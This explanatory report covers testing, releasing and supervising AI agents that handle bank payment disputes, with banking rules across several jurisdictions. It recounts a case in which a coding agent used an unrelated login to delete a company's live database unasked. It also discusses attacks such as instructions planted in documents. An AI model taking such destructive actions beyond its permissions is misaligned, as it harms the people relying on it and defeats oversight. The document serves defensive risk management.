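The 72 percent is the sum of the first two answers. Every respondent had to choose a weakest area, so a bank with a working stop switch could still have chosen stop procedures. But in its 28 May press release, Wolters Kluwer (2026) describes the 34.35 percent as respondents whose stop procedures "aren't in place".

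In a survey reported by IT-Online, 42 percent of banks lacked a defined switch for AI models that cross preset limits. This gap is less dangerous while agents mostly advise. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 80 percent of the 196 British financial firms surveyed use AI agents, but only 2 percent give any of them broad autonomy.

### A deleted database

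A case from April 2026 shows which of these measures would help against a very fast mistake. PocketOS, a small company that sells booking software to car rental firms, was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Claude Opus 4.6. According to the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent hit a login problem during a routine task in a test environment. It found another login in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, and nobody had asked for it.

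PocketOS had created that login to manage web addresses. Crane blames Railway for offering no narrower permissions. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower ones existed but admits that the choice wasn't obvious. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the direct connection the agent used deleted the volume immediately.

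| Measure | Would it have helped PocketOS? |
|---|---|
| Narrow credential | Yes, because a login limited to web addresses couldn't have deleted the volume |
| Hold before the action | Yes, and Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to direct connections |
| Backups that the login can't reach | Yes, because the same request made the ordinary backups appear to be gone |
| Rate limit | No, because the agent needed only one request |
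| Alarm and stop switch | No, because the damage was complete after nine seconds |
| Independent log | Only afterwards, to establish what the agent had done |

Crane asked the agent for an explanation, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. He treats that answer as a confession, but the request that reached Railway is much better evidence of what the agent did.

While Railway looked for the data, Crane restored a three-month-old copy and helped his clients rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer clients were no longer in his database but were still paying through an outside payment company. If the fictional bank restored a copy that old, it would lose track of about 450,000 disputes while the card networks continued to process the chargebacks.

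Railway recovered the data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab mentions off-site disaster backups but doesn't say whether the data came from them. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. A Railway employee told that customer in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletions over the direct connection were immediate and permanent.

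## What should a bank test before the agent writes to live records?

PocketOS discovered how much access its coding agent's login had when the agent deleted the live database. A bank can find this out with less risk by having an agent work first on copies of old cases, then alongside staff, and only later on real balances.

### Six stages of release

The fictional bank could release its disputes agent in six stages. The numbers are examples. A serious error here means changing the wrong customer's records, crediting the same dispute twice, missing a legal deadline or notice, or sending data out of the bank without permission.

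| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to advance | What forces a step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Decides closed cases in a copy of the bank's systems | 3,000 random cases without a serious error | Any serious error, after which the bank fixes the cause and draws new cases |
| Shadow running | Works on today's disputes while staff decide them without seeing its answers | 90 days without a serious error, and no more wrong decisions than staff make | A serious error, or a kind of dispute that the replay lacked |
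| Read-only use | Collects evidence for staff | 1,000 summaries that staff have checked against the originals without finding an invented fact | An unexplained request for an unrelated customer's file |
| Drafts | Prepares changes and letters, which staff release | Reviewers catch 80 percent of planted errors, and fewer than 1 percent of drafts are wrong | The catch rate falls below 80 percent |
| Small reversible writes | Gives provisional credits of up to 100 dollars in 50 disputes a day | 3,000 credits without a serious error | One serious error |
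| Wider writes | Gives credits of up to 1,000 dollars in a growing share of disputes, while people still approve denials | The same evidence again before each increase | A serious error, or an alarm that staff can't explain |

Replaying old cases is cheap and harms nobody, but a careless replay makes an agent look better than it is. The bank has to restore each file to its state on the day of the decision, or the agent may find the answer in a later note. Some of the old decisions were also wrong, so experienced staff should decide a sample of the cases again. The archive of closed disputes contains only complaints that somebody recognised as disputes, so the bank has to draw from all customer messages to test whether the agent mistakes a complaint for a simple question.

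When a bank tests the agent by replaying past cases, the agent can't get answers to questions that nobody asked the customer at the time. Shadow running has the same limitation, because the agent can't contact customers, but it exposes the agent to this month's scams and merchant files. It should last 90 days because some debit card investigations take that long. When the agent and the employee disagree, a reviewer should decide between their answers without knowing which one was the agent's. The reviewer should also check some cases in which the two agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

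A low rejection rate at the drafts stage may only mean that reviewers have stopped reading. The bank can correct for this by planting errors in some drafts and measuring how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers reject 1 percent of the agent's drafts as wrong but catch only half of the planted errors, the true error rate is probably about 2 percent.

At 50 credits a day, the bank needs 60 days to collect 3,000, but the agent can wrongly pay out at most 5,000 dollars a day. The bank should choose the 50 disputes at random from all eligible ones so that it can compare them with similar cases that staff handled.

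Returning the agent to an earlier stage should take minutes, because the bank only has to revoke its access to the credit tool. Few firms are near the later stages. Lewis Silkin reports that fewer than 10 percent of respondents to the 2026 British survey expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or start payments, even counting planned deployments.

### How many clean cases are enough?

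Suppose the bank wants to show that the agent makes a serious error in fewer than 0.1 percent of disputes, which could still mean up to five a day. It tests n cases and finds no serious errors. If the cases are independent and the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which that chance is 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

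So 300 clean cases support a claim of under 1 percent, and a claim of under 0.1 percent needs about 3,000. If the agent makes a serious error during the test, the bank needs more cases to support the same claim:

| Serious errors found | 95% upper bound | Cases needed to claim under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | About 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | About 10,500 |

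The bank must decide how many cases to test before it starts. If it keeps adding cases until the result looks good, the 95 percent confidence level no longer holds.

Requiring zero serious errors also rejects good agents. An agent with a true serious error rate of 0.02 percent, a fifth of the 0.1 percent limit, would pass a 3,000-case test only 55 percent of the time. If the bank instead tests 10,500 cases and allows up to five serious errors, this agent would pass about 98 percent of the time, while an agent with a 0.1 percent rate would pass only 5 percent of the time. A bank with 5,000 disputes a day has enough closed cases for the larger test.

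An agent tends to get the same result each time it repeats a case, so running 300 cases ten times each doesn't produce 3,000 independent trials. If the result never varies, ten runs give no more information than one, and the upper bound on the failure rate remains 1 percent. Cases from a single week or a single shop also resemble each other, so the bank should draw them from a whole year.

### Attacks and rare, costly errors

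The 3/n rule assumes that future disputes resemble a random draw from the tested ones, but an attacker deliberately chooses files that make the agent fail. Suppose the agent handles 3,000 merchant files without error, and the bank calculates an upper bound of 0.1 percent on its failure rate. If a shop then finds one wording that makes the model report a house number where there is none, the shop will put that wording in every file it sends, and the agent will fail on all of them.

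Repeated attempts by the same attacker aren't independent. In about a fifth of cases, all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed as it operated a computer without safeguards, which would almost never happen if the attempts were independent. Attacks must have nearly always failed in some situations and succeeded easily in others, and a fraudster needs only one situation where they succeed easily.

The bank should record whether any attack succeeded within a fixed amount of effort, such as two weeks of work by skilled testers who know how the agent is built and can adapt to its defences. It should also record what each successful attack achieved, because a false answer about one courier record is a much smaller failure than a credit to a stranger's account.

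To test separately how much damage an attacker could do, the bank can assume that the attacker already controls the model. It replaces the model with a script that sends the most harmful tool calls it can, such as a credit to another customer, a second credit for the same case, a credit of 4,800 dollars instead of 480, a change of phone number, or a request with an expired key. The bank's systems must refuse every one. Conventional code usually returns the same result for the same request, so the bank can learn more about these limits from a few hundred such tests than from thousands of conversations with the agent.

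The bank also has to create the conditions for rare errors on purpose, even when no attacker is involved, for example by giving the agent two customers with the same name or by losing the reply to a credit request. An error that occurs once in 100,000 disputes would occur at the fictional bank every 20 days, but ruling out that rate would take about 300,000 test cases without an error. The problem is more extreme in aviation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives the American target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and by the 3/n rule, demonstrating that by testing alone would take three billion hours without such an error.

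An average score can also hide rare but catastrophic failures. The same paper leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time may do catastrophic harm in the other 1 percent. It reports separately how often an agent breaks a rule and how severe the breaches are, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. Those weights are too close together for a bank, because one leaked address file can matter more than any number of badly worded letters. Counting serious errors is safer than relying on a weighted score.

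### What belongs in the test set

The test has to cover the whole system the bank will use, with the same model, instructions, tools and permissions. The agent must also search the bank's policies itself during the test, because having to do so made one model perform worse in *FraudBench*.

| Part of the test set | What it contains | What the bank measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary disputes | Random closed cases and customer messages | Right outcome and right process, as two separate scores |
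| Policy rules | For each rule, three requests that break it and three that only just comply | Wrong approvals and wrong refusals |
| Fraud | Fraudulent callers, each with an honest customer who makes a similar request | Attacks stopped and honest customers served |
| Planted instructions | Commands in PDFs, payment references and case notes, some of them invisible | What the agent did, and what the bank's systems let through |
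| Linked accounts | Joint accounts, shared phones, a family tablet, customers with the same name | Any access to or change in an account outside the case |
| Faults | Lost replies, slow systems, renamed fields | Duplicates, false claims of success and abandoned cases |
| Customer groups | Pairs of identical cases in which only the age, name or style of English differs | Differences in denials, credits and delays |

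The two scores for ordinary disputes are meant to catch false passes. The honest twins are needed because an agent that refused everyone would stop every fraud and so pass the fraud tests. If the agent turned away 5 percent of honest customers, the fictional bank would fail about 250 people a day. To test linked accounts, the bank should invent the families and give each account a recognisable false address, so that a leak is obvious if the address appears in another customer's letter.

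*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* suggests testing faults by running the same tasks with and without them, then dividing the success rate with faults by the rate without. An agent that solves 90 percent of cases normally and 72 percent when systems time out scores 0.8. The paper applies the same method to reordered fields, changed date formats and reworded requests. It measures consistency by running each task several times and computing (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. The result is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, so a bank should read it together with the success rate. The paper tested 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks and found that gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability, so a bank should still run these tests when it uses a more capable model.

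A test set can have gaps that nobody notices. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) had AI judges list the policy rules that each test task would break, and counted a rule as covered if at least three tasks broke it. In the 50 airline tasks of τ³-bench, a carefully made benchmark from the same family as τ-Banking, one judge found 31 percent of the rules covered and another found 46 percent. These figures are approximate, since the judges' scores agreed only moderately to strongly with those of one human annotator. A bank can do the same count by hand for its disputes policy.

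Koren and colleagues also examined low-scoring tasks that language models had written. The answer keys left out required questions or a confirmation, miscalculated compensation, or included forbidden actions. If a bank generates test cases with a model, compliance staff should check the answer key before anyone scores an agent against it.

Comparing denial rates takes many cases. If the bank denies about 20 percent of claims and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a two-percentage-point gap between two groups, it needs about 6,300 disputes from each. A gap may also have an innocent cause, such as older customers disputing different kinds of purchase. The paired cases avoid this problem because everything except the customer stays the same. But they miss unfairness in the evidence itself, such as courier records that are poorer in rural areas, so the bank needs both comparisons.

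Developers will adjust the agent until it passes the test cases they can see. The testing team should keep some cases hidden from them and replace any it reveals.

### When to test again

A test result applies to the system that the bank tested. *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*, an article by The Paypers (2026), reports that some firms did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. It also reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat customers, wants "continuous, conditional assurance" for AI agents. For the fictional bank, this could mean that approval lapses after certain changes:

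| Change | What to repeat | Where the agent resumes |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | The whole test set | Shadow running |
| New instructions to the model | Ordinary disputes, policy rules and attacks | Drafts |
| New tool or wider permission | Scripted tool calls, attacks and linked accounts | Drafts, for actions that use the new tool or permission |
| New policy text | Cases under the changed rule, and a random sample of all others | Drafts, for the affected disputes |
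| An incident or a new kind of attack | The new case, with variations | Depends on the damage |

The random sample after a policy change is meant to catch accidents like the deleted heading in the disputes policy. A small correction to the agent's instructions can also have side effects, but requiring 90 days of shadow running after every edited sentence would discourage the bank from fixing known faults. Returning the agent to drafts after each correction is a reasonable compromise.

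The bank should compare the old and new versions of the agent case by case. Suppose that, out of 3,000 cases, the new version gets 20 right that the old one got wrong, but gets 40 wrong that the old one got right. The success rate falls by only 0.7 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for chance. If the versions were equally good, the 60 changed results would split at least this unevenly only about one time in 70. Staff should read the 40 new failures, because they may all concern the same kind of customer.

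A vendor may also change something without telling the bank. If the bank ran the same 200 cases every night, it would detect a large shift in the agent's behavior by the next morning, but not a subtle one.

### What to demand of the vendor

Many banks will buy the agent, so much of this testing depends on what the vendor allows. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 81 percent of respondents in the British survey relied on vendor assurance and contracts for their most important third-party AI systems. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA found some firms accepted such assurances without testing them. An agent with an advertised accuracy of 98 percent could mishandle 100 disputes a day at the fictional bank, or far more if the vendor doesn't count missing notices as errors.

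The bank should ask for a separate copy of the product where it can replay its own cases and attack the agent. The contract has to explicitly permit those attacks and let the bank keep the results and discuss them with its supervisor. The bank also needs a complete record of the agent's tool calls, because a transcript of the conversation can't show whether the agent opened the wrong file.

The model provider should give the bank enough notice of a model change to complete its tests, and should keep the old version available until then. If a new model has to go through 90 days of shadow running, 30 days' notice is too short. One firm in the FCA's examples had to redesign its product when the underlying model was retired, while another had built its service to work with several providers. A second provider's model would still count as a new model, so the bank should test it before it needs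 it.

The incident history should include near misses, faults that other customers reported, and how long the vendor took to warn customers. Salesloft's customers would have needed such a warning within days. The list of subcontractors should name every company that receives customer data or holds a login, including the model's developer and the cloud provider. After BodySnatcher, a bank should also ask whether any secret key is the same for every customer.

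Lewis Silkin lists audit rights, model updates and incident management among the terms that firms now negotiate, but reports that only a minority of firms had tested a plan for leaving a provider. A small bank may not get everything it asks for. If it doesn't, it can keep the product at the read-only or drafts stage, where untested behaviour does less harm.

### Published trials

Regulators and banks have published very little evidence of how such agents perform on live cases. The best-known programme is the FCA's AI Live Testing, in which firms try AI systems in real markets with advice from the FCA and Advai, a British company that tests AI. The FCA (2025) offers its Supercharged Sandbox to firms at an earlier, experimental stage, so the two programmes roughly follow the order of a staged release.

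The first group of firms in the FCA's AI Live Testing began in October 2025 and included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing* (2026). Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms* lists debt resolution, financial advice and complaints handling among the uses. The second group began in April 2026 and has eight members, including Barclays, UBS and Lloyds' Scottish Widows, according to FX News Group's *Barclays, Experian, Lloyds, and UBS chosen by FCA to live test AI* (2026). Its projects include payments by AI agents and money laundering detection. None of these reports mentions payment disputes, and the closest use they list is complaints handling.

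The programme hasn't produced error rates that a bank could compare with its own. The FCA (2026) plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Because the programme has few firms and their uses differ widely, banks will probably learn more from the evaluation about testing methods than about how often agents fail.

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice from October, draws partly on the programme. In one example that reports a result, a firm used AI to improve its replies to complaints and tried the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. That is a sensible test of a letter, but a customer can find a letter clear and still have lost 480 dollars through a wrong decision. BMO's test of STAGE is more relevant here, though its 50 disputes were synthetic.

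### Release checklist

The bank should complete this list before each stage that gives the agent more access, and again after any change that returns the agent to an earlier stage. Nobody who built the agent may sign off on its test results, for the same reason that a maker can't be the checker. One named executive must sign last. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be able to explain who oversees an AI model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for using it.

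| Item | Evidence | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has only the tools and data its task requires | List of permissions, each with a reason | Head of disputes, who oversees the agent day to day |
| The bank's systems refuse forbidden tool calls | Results of the scripted calls | Head of information security |
| Serious errors are rare enough | Number of cases, errors found and upper bound | Head of independent model testing |
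| Credits, notices and deadlines follow the law | Process scores for each rule | Chief compliance officer |
| Attackers can do only limited damage | Every successful attack and what it reached | Head of information security |
| The agent stops fraud and still serves honest customers | Both rates, side by side | Head of fraud prevention |
| Linked accounts stay private and unchanged | Results from the invented families | Head of privacy |
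| Customer groups get equal treatment | Denial rates and paired cases | Chief compliance officer |
| Reviewers catch mistakes | Catch rate for planted errors and cases per reviewer | Head of operations |
| Staff can stop the agent and repair its changes | Times from a rehearsal on the live system | Head of technology |
| The vendor has met the bank's demands | Contract, incident history and list of subcontractors | Head of supplier risk |
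| People can take over the open cases | Rehearsed staffing plan, sorted by legal deadline | Head of operations |
| The next stage may begin | All signatures above, known faults and the conditions for stepping back | The accountable executive |

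## What do bank supervisors require?

The executive who signs the release checklist may later have to defend it to a supervisor, a public authority that oversees banks. For AI agents, supervisors in the US, the EU, the UK and Singapore mostly rely on older rules, such as those on information security, vendors and the treatment of customers. Some of these rules are legally binding, while others are guidance on good practice, from which the bank may depart.

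### The US guidance that leaves agents out

On 17 April 2026, three federal supervisors replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The three are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and oversees many state banks. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13.

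Under the old guidance, SR 11-7 from 2011, supervisors asked banks to validate their models, keep checking the results and have people who hadn't built a model challenge its assumptions. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance still covers validation and monitoring, but it ties the effort to the bank's size, complexity and the risk its models pose. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The OCC also withdrew its examiners' booklet on model risk, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering.

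The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". At the fictional bank, the guidance would therefore cover a conventional fraud score that the disputes agent reads, but not the agent itself. It also wouldn't cover the code that releases credits of up to 1,000 dollars, because the agencies' definition of a model excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

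A bank must still decide how to control tools that the guidance does not cover. According to a footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's blog post, the bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide those controls. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* describes the same instruction, which does not list specific controls. Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC promises not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

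In April, the agencies also planned to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including agents. In June, that request was still only a plan, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The request would impose no rules but would help the agencies decide whether to write any. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has called for assessing whether existing AI guidance is "fit for the future".

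The FDIC has since published a separate request about its examinations of banks' technology. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the FDIC lists agentic AI among the technologies changing the threats to banks and asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from a properly controlled experiment. The answer could affect a staged release, because an agent that gives 50 small credits a day is an experiment on real accounts.

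### What OCC examiners may look for

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a framework that its examiners, the staff who inspect banks, can use to assess generative and agentic AI. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes the framework as the first AI-specific one from a federal bank regulator. The OCC calls these technologies "super intelligence", the federal government's name for AI since an executive order this autumn. The OCC (2026) used AI to help prepare the framework's text, and a person reviewed and approved it.

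The OCC's framework creates no new duties. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. But examiners may refer to it when they inspect a bank, so the fictional bank would be unwise to ignore it.

The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains the framework's four illustrative tiers. Tier 4 covers uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1 covers uses with significant autonomy and a possible effect on customers or money.

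The OCC puts real-time credit decisions in Tier 1 and an agent's messages to customers in Tier 2, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). A disputes agent would probably belong in Tier 1 if it issues credits without a person's approval, and in a lower tier if it only collects evidence for staff.

The OCC suggests that a bank describe what an agent may do in terms the bank can test. Activity outside the approved purpose may then count as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable", according to a passage that Mayer Brown quotes. If the disputes agent opened the husband's account and correctly concluded that he made the 480 dollar purchase, an examiner could still treat the search as a failure.

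The OCC warns that high-volume approvals can undermine human oversight, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). The OCC also says that a reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject an action. At the fictional bank, 71 reviewers who each spend two minutes on a change would meet this standard less well than 29 who read the evidence, even though the larger group approves every change.

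The OCC also recognises that a system can keep running normally while it does harm. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* lists safeguards including rate limits, restricted permissions, fallback procedures and ways to suspend an agent. Legal 500 reports that after a failure, a bank may need to find every affected customer, assess the harm to each and have someone independent verify the repairs.

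When a bank buys a product from a vendor, the OCC asks whether the bank can see what the vendor's agents do and whether the contract assigns responsibility for their errors. Greenberg Traurig points out that these questions also apply to the vendor's own suppliers, such as the developer of the underlying model, with whom the bank may have no contract.

Examiners were asking such questions before November. Every bank examination includes a conversation about AI, one of CNA's unnamed sources said in June. In October, Khaleej Times published a Reuters report, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), on what the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve were asking about agents. That report also relied on unnamed sources. The table pairs those questions with evidence that the fictional bank could show.

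| Examiners' question | Evidence from the fictional bank |
|---|---|
| What limits does the bank place on the agent? | The list of permissions, with a reason for each |
| How does it monitor and approve the agent's actions? | Alarm records, and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch |
| Can it track and audit the agent's decisions? | The full log of one dispute, from the first message to the outcome |
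| What stops the agent from exceeding its authority? | Results of the scripted tool calls that the bank's systems had to refuse |
| Do people remain involved in key decisions? | The approval rule for denied claims |
| How can the bank shut the agent down? | Times from a rehearsal on the live system |

### US duties that apply anyway

Other US rules cover an agent because they apply to customer data or to the bank's conduct, whatever software the bank uses. Examples are Regulation E's deadlines and the federal information security standards for banks, which the supervisors issued under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. Although they are officially titled "guidelines", the standards require every bank to have a written security programme for customer information.

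Under these standards, a bank must consider a list of measures and adopt those that suit its risks. The list includes access controls, monitoring for attacks, and dual control, the principle behind maker-checker. The bank must also test its main controls regularly, and the people who run or review the tests must be independent of those who maintain the security programme. A service account that opens 2 million files for work on one dispute would be hard to defend under these standards, although they don't forbid it by name.

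New York's cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, is more specific. It applies to banks and other firms licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services, so it covers many state-chartered banks but generally not national ones. A covered bank must limit each user's access to what the job requires, review access rights at least once a year, and test yearly whether intruders can break in. It must also keep, for at least five years, records that let it reconstruct material financial transactions. In October 2024, the department explained how firms should apply these rules to threats from AI, without adding new requirements.

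Federal guidance on vendors is becoming looser. The 2023 version covers vendor relationships from planning to termination and lists 17 points for contract negotiations, including audit rights and subcontracting, according to Mondaq's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updates To Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*. On 11 September 2026, federal banking agencies proposed to replace it. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*, they found that banks had often treated the 2023 guidance as a set of fixed requirements and applied it too uniformly.

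The proposal would let a bank accept some remaining risk where removing it is impractical or alternatives are limited. A bank wouldn't face supervisory action solely for departing from the final guidance. The agencies have extended the original 16 November deadline for comments (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). The 2023 guidance stays in place until they adopt a replacement. A small bank may find it harder to insist on audit rights from an AI vendor if its supervisor asks for less.

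### Useful flexibility or a gap?

One view is that the agencies were right to leave agents out of SR 26-2. A detailed rule from April could already be out of date, and it might have required banks to validate an agent only once, like a credit score, even though an agent's behaviour can change with every new model or instruction. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies excluded the technology because it changes too fast for a fixed framework, and that banks still have to govern it. Harker (2026), who was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia until 2025, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have tools they can use now.

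American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the guidance for leaving bankers to resolve many concerns about agents on their own. Examiners may also have less power to correct a bank that handles these concerns badly. In September, the OCC and the FDIC adopted a rule that defines an "unsafe or unsound practice" and sets standards for when examiners may issue formal findings. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wants regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks. She warned that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

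For a disputes agent, the exclusion leaves a smaller gap than it appears to, because federal standards already cover access to customer data and Regulation E already specifies what a correct investigation includes. But no binding federal standard covers testing the agent's judgement before release. A bank could put an agent on live disputes after 300 test cases instead of 3,000 without breaking SR 26-2, and the OCC's framework sets no number either. A bank can use that freedom to design better tests than an agency could have written in April, or to skip testing.

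### What FINRA tells brokers

The clearest US description of the risks comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warns that AI agents may act without a person's approval, exceed the authority the user meant to give them, or store and disclose sensitive data. They may also take so many steps that nobody can trace how they reached a result, lack knowledge of the field, or pursue a badly chosen goal at the customer's expense.

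FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access and data handling, where to require a person's oversight, how to track the agent's actions and how to restrict what it can do. Almost all of this applies to a disputes agent too, but FINRA wrote it for brokers and added no new legal requirements. A bank can use these suggestions as a checklist but can't cite them as proof that it has satisfied its own supervisor.

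The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body for securities regulators, has a 2026 toolkit on AI. IOSCO can't bind banks, and its focus on securities markets makes the toolkit less relevant to a bank's disputes team than to its trading desk.

### The European Union

The EU has more binding rules on access and records than the US. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU banks since 17 January 2025. It covers the information systems on which a bank runs AI agents, although it was not written for such agents.

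DORA's technical standards require banks to give each user the least access the work requires, avoid shared accounts as far as possible and be able to identify who did what. A single service account for several disputes agents is hard to reconcile with these requirements. Banks must also protect their logs against tampering. When a bank changes its software, the people who approve the change must be independent of those who asked for it or carry it out. This rule applies to a new version of the agent, but not to each credit the agent gives.

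DORA requires a bank to test the systems behind its critical or important functions at least once a year. Larger banks that supervisors select must also let testers imitate real attackers on live systems, normally every three years. Contracts with vendors that support those functions must include rights to inspect and audit the vendor, and the bank needs a plan for leaving the vendor. An EU bank can tell the vendor that the law requires such contract terms, while a US bank negotiates for them under guidance.

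Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by a machine alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank can rely on exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but it must then let the customer give her view, contest the decision and have a person review it. If an automated decision denies an EU customer's claim for 480 euros that she may be legally owed, she has a strong argument that Article 22 applies.

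Putting an employee's name on the denial may not be enough to make it a human decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, a disputes agent's recommendation might count as the decision if staff almost always follow it. To show that staff do exercise judgment, the bank could report how often they reject the agent's recommendations and what share of deliberately planted errors they catch.

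The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. For uses named in its Annex III, those duties now start on 2 December 2027. Annex III doesn't list payment disputes. Its nearest financial entry covers systems that judge whether a person is creditworthy, and exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Another entry covers AI that helps courts or alternative dispute resolution bodies apply the law, but a bank answering its own customer's claim isn't normally such a body.

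A disputes agent is therefore probably not high-risk. This could change if the bank used the agent's findings to judge creditworthiness, for example by lowering a customer's credit score after the agent rejected her claim. The Act also requires an agent that chats with customers to identify itself as an AI system, unless this is obvious.

### The United Kingdom

British supervisors apply existing rules to AI instead of writing separate ones. Under the Senior Managers regime, a bank must name the senior people responsible for each main area of its business. If the bank breaks a rule in an executive's area, the supervisor can ask whether that executive took reasonable steps to prevent it. The signed release checklist would be useful evidence of those steps, provided the people who signed it relied on real tests.

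The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. Firms must also monitor outcomes for different groups of customers. An agent that always misread courier records from shared buildings could breach the duty even if every denial followed the bank's written policy. A bank that monitored only whether the agent completed each step would miss the error.

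In January 2026, the FCA opened a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail finance over the longer term. The examples of good and poor practice that the FCA published in October show what it looks for now, including continuous assurance for agents.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of British banks, has model risk principles for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Unlike SR 26-2, these principles do not exclude generative or agentic AI. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed Britain's version of Article 22. A bank may now automate most decisions that significantly affect a customer, unless they use especially sensitive data such as health records. It must still tell the customer about the decision, let her contest it and have a person review it if she asks.

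Khaleej Times reports that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because the supervisors fear that advances in AI could cause serious disruption sooner than they had expected.

### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 and took comments until 31 January 2026. Unlike SR 26-2, the guidelines explicitly cover generative AI and agents. Under the proposal, a bank would keep an inventory of its AI systems and rate each one by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the bank relies on it. The rating would determine how much testing, human oversight and monitoring the system needs.

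MAS proposed a 12-month transition after it issues the final guidelines, so guidelines issued in 2026 wouldn't apply in full before 2027. Like other MAS guidelines, they wouldn't be law, but MAS can consider a bank's compliance when assessing its risk.

In Singapore, an existing MAS technology notice requires banks to protect customer information from unauthorised access. Separate, non-binding guidelines recommend least privilege and a "never alone" principle, under which no one carries out a sensitive operation alone. An agent that both prepares and releases a large credit would go against that principle.

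### How soon the bank must report an incident

A bank that operates in several countries may have to report the same fault to several authorities, each with its own clock:

| Rule | What starts the clock | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's technology notice | The bank discovers a severe system fault or security breach | Within 1 hour |
| DORA | The bank classifies an incident as major | Within 4 hours, and no later than 24 hours after learning of the incident |
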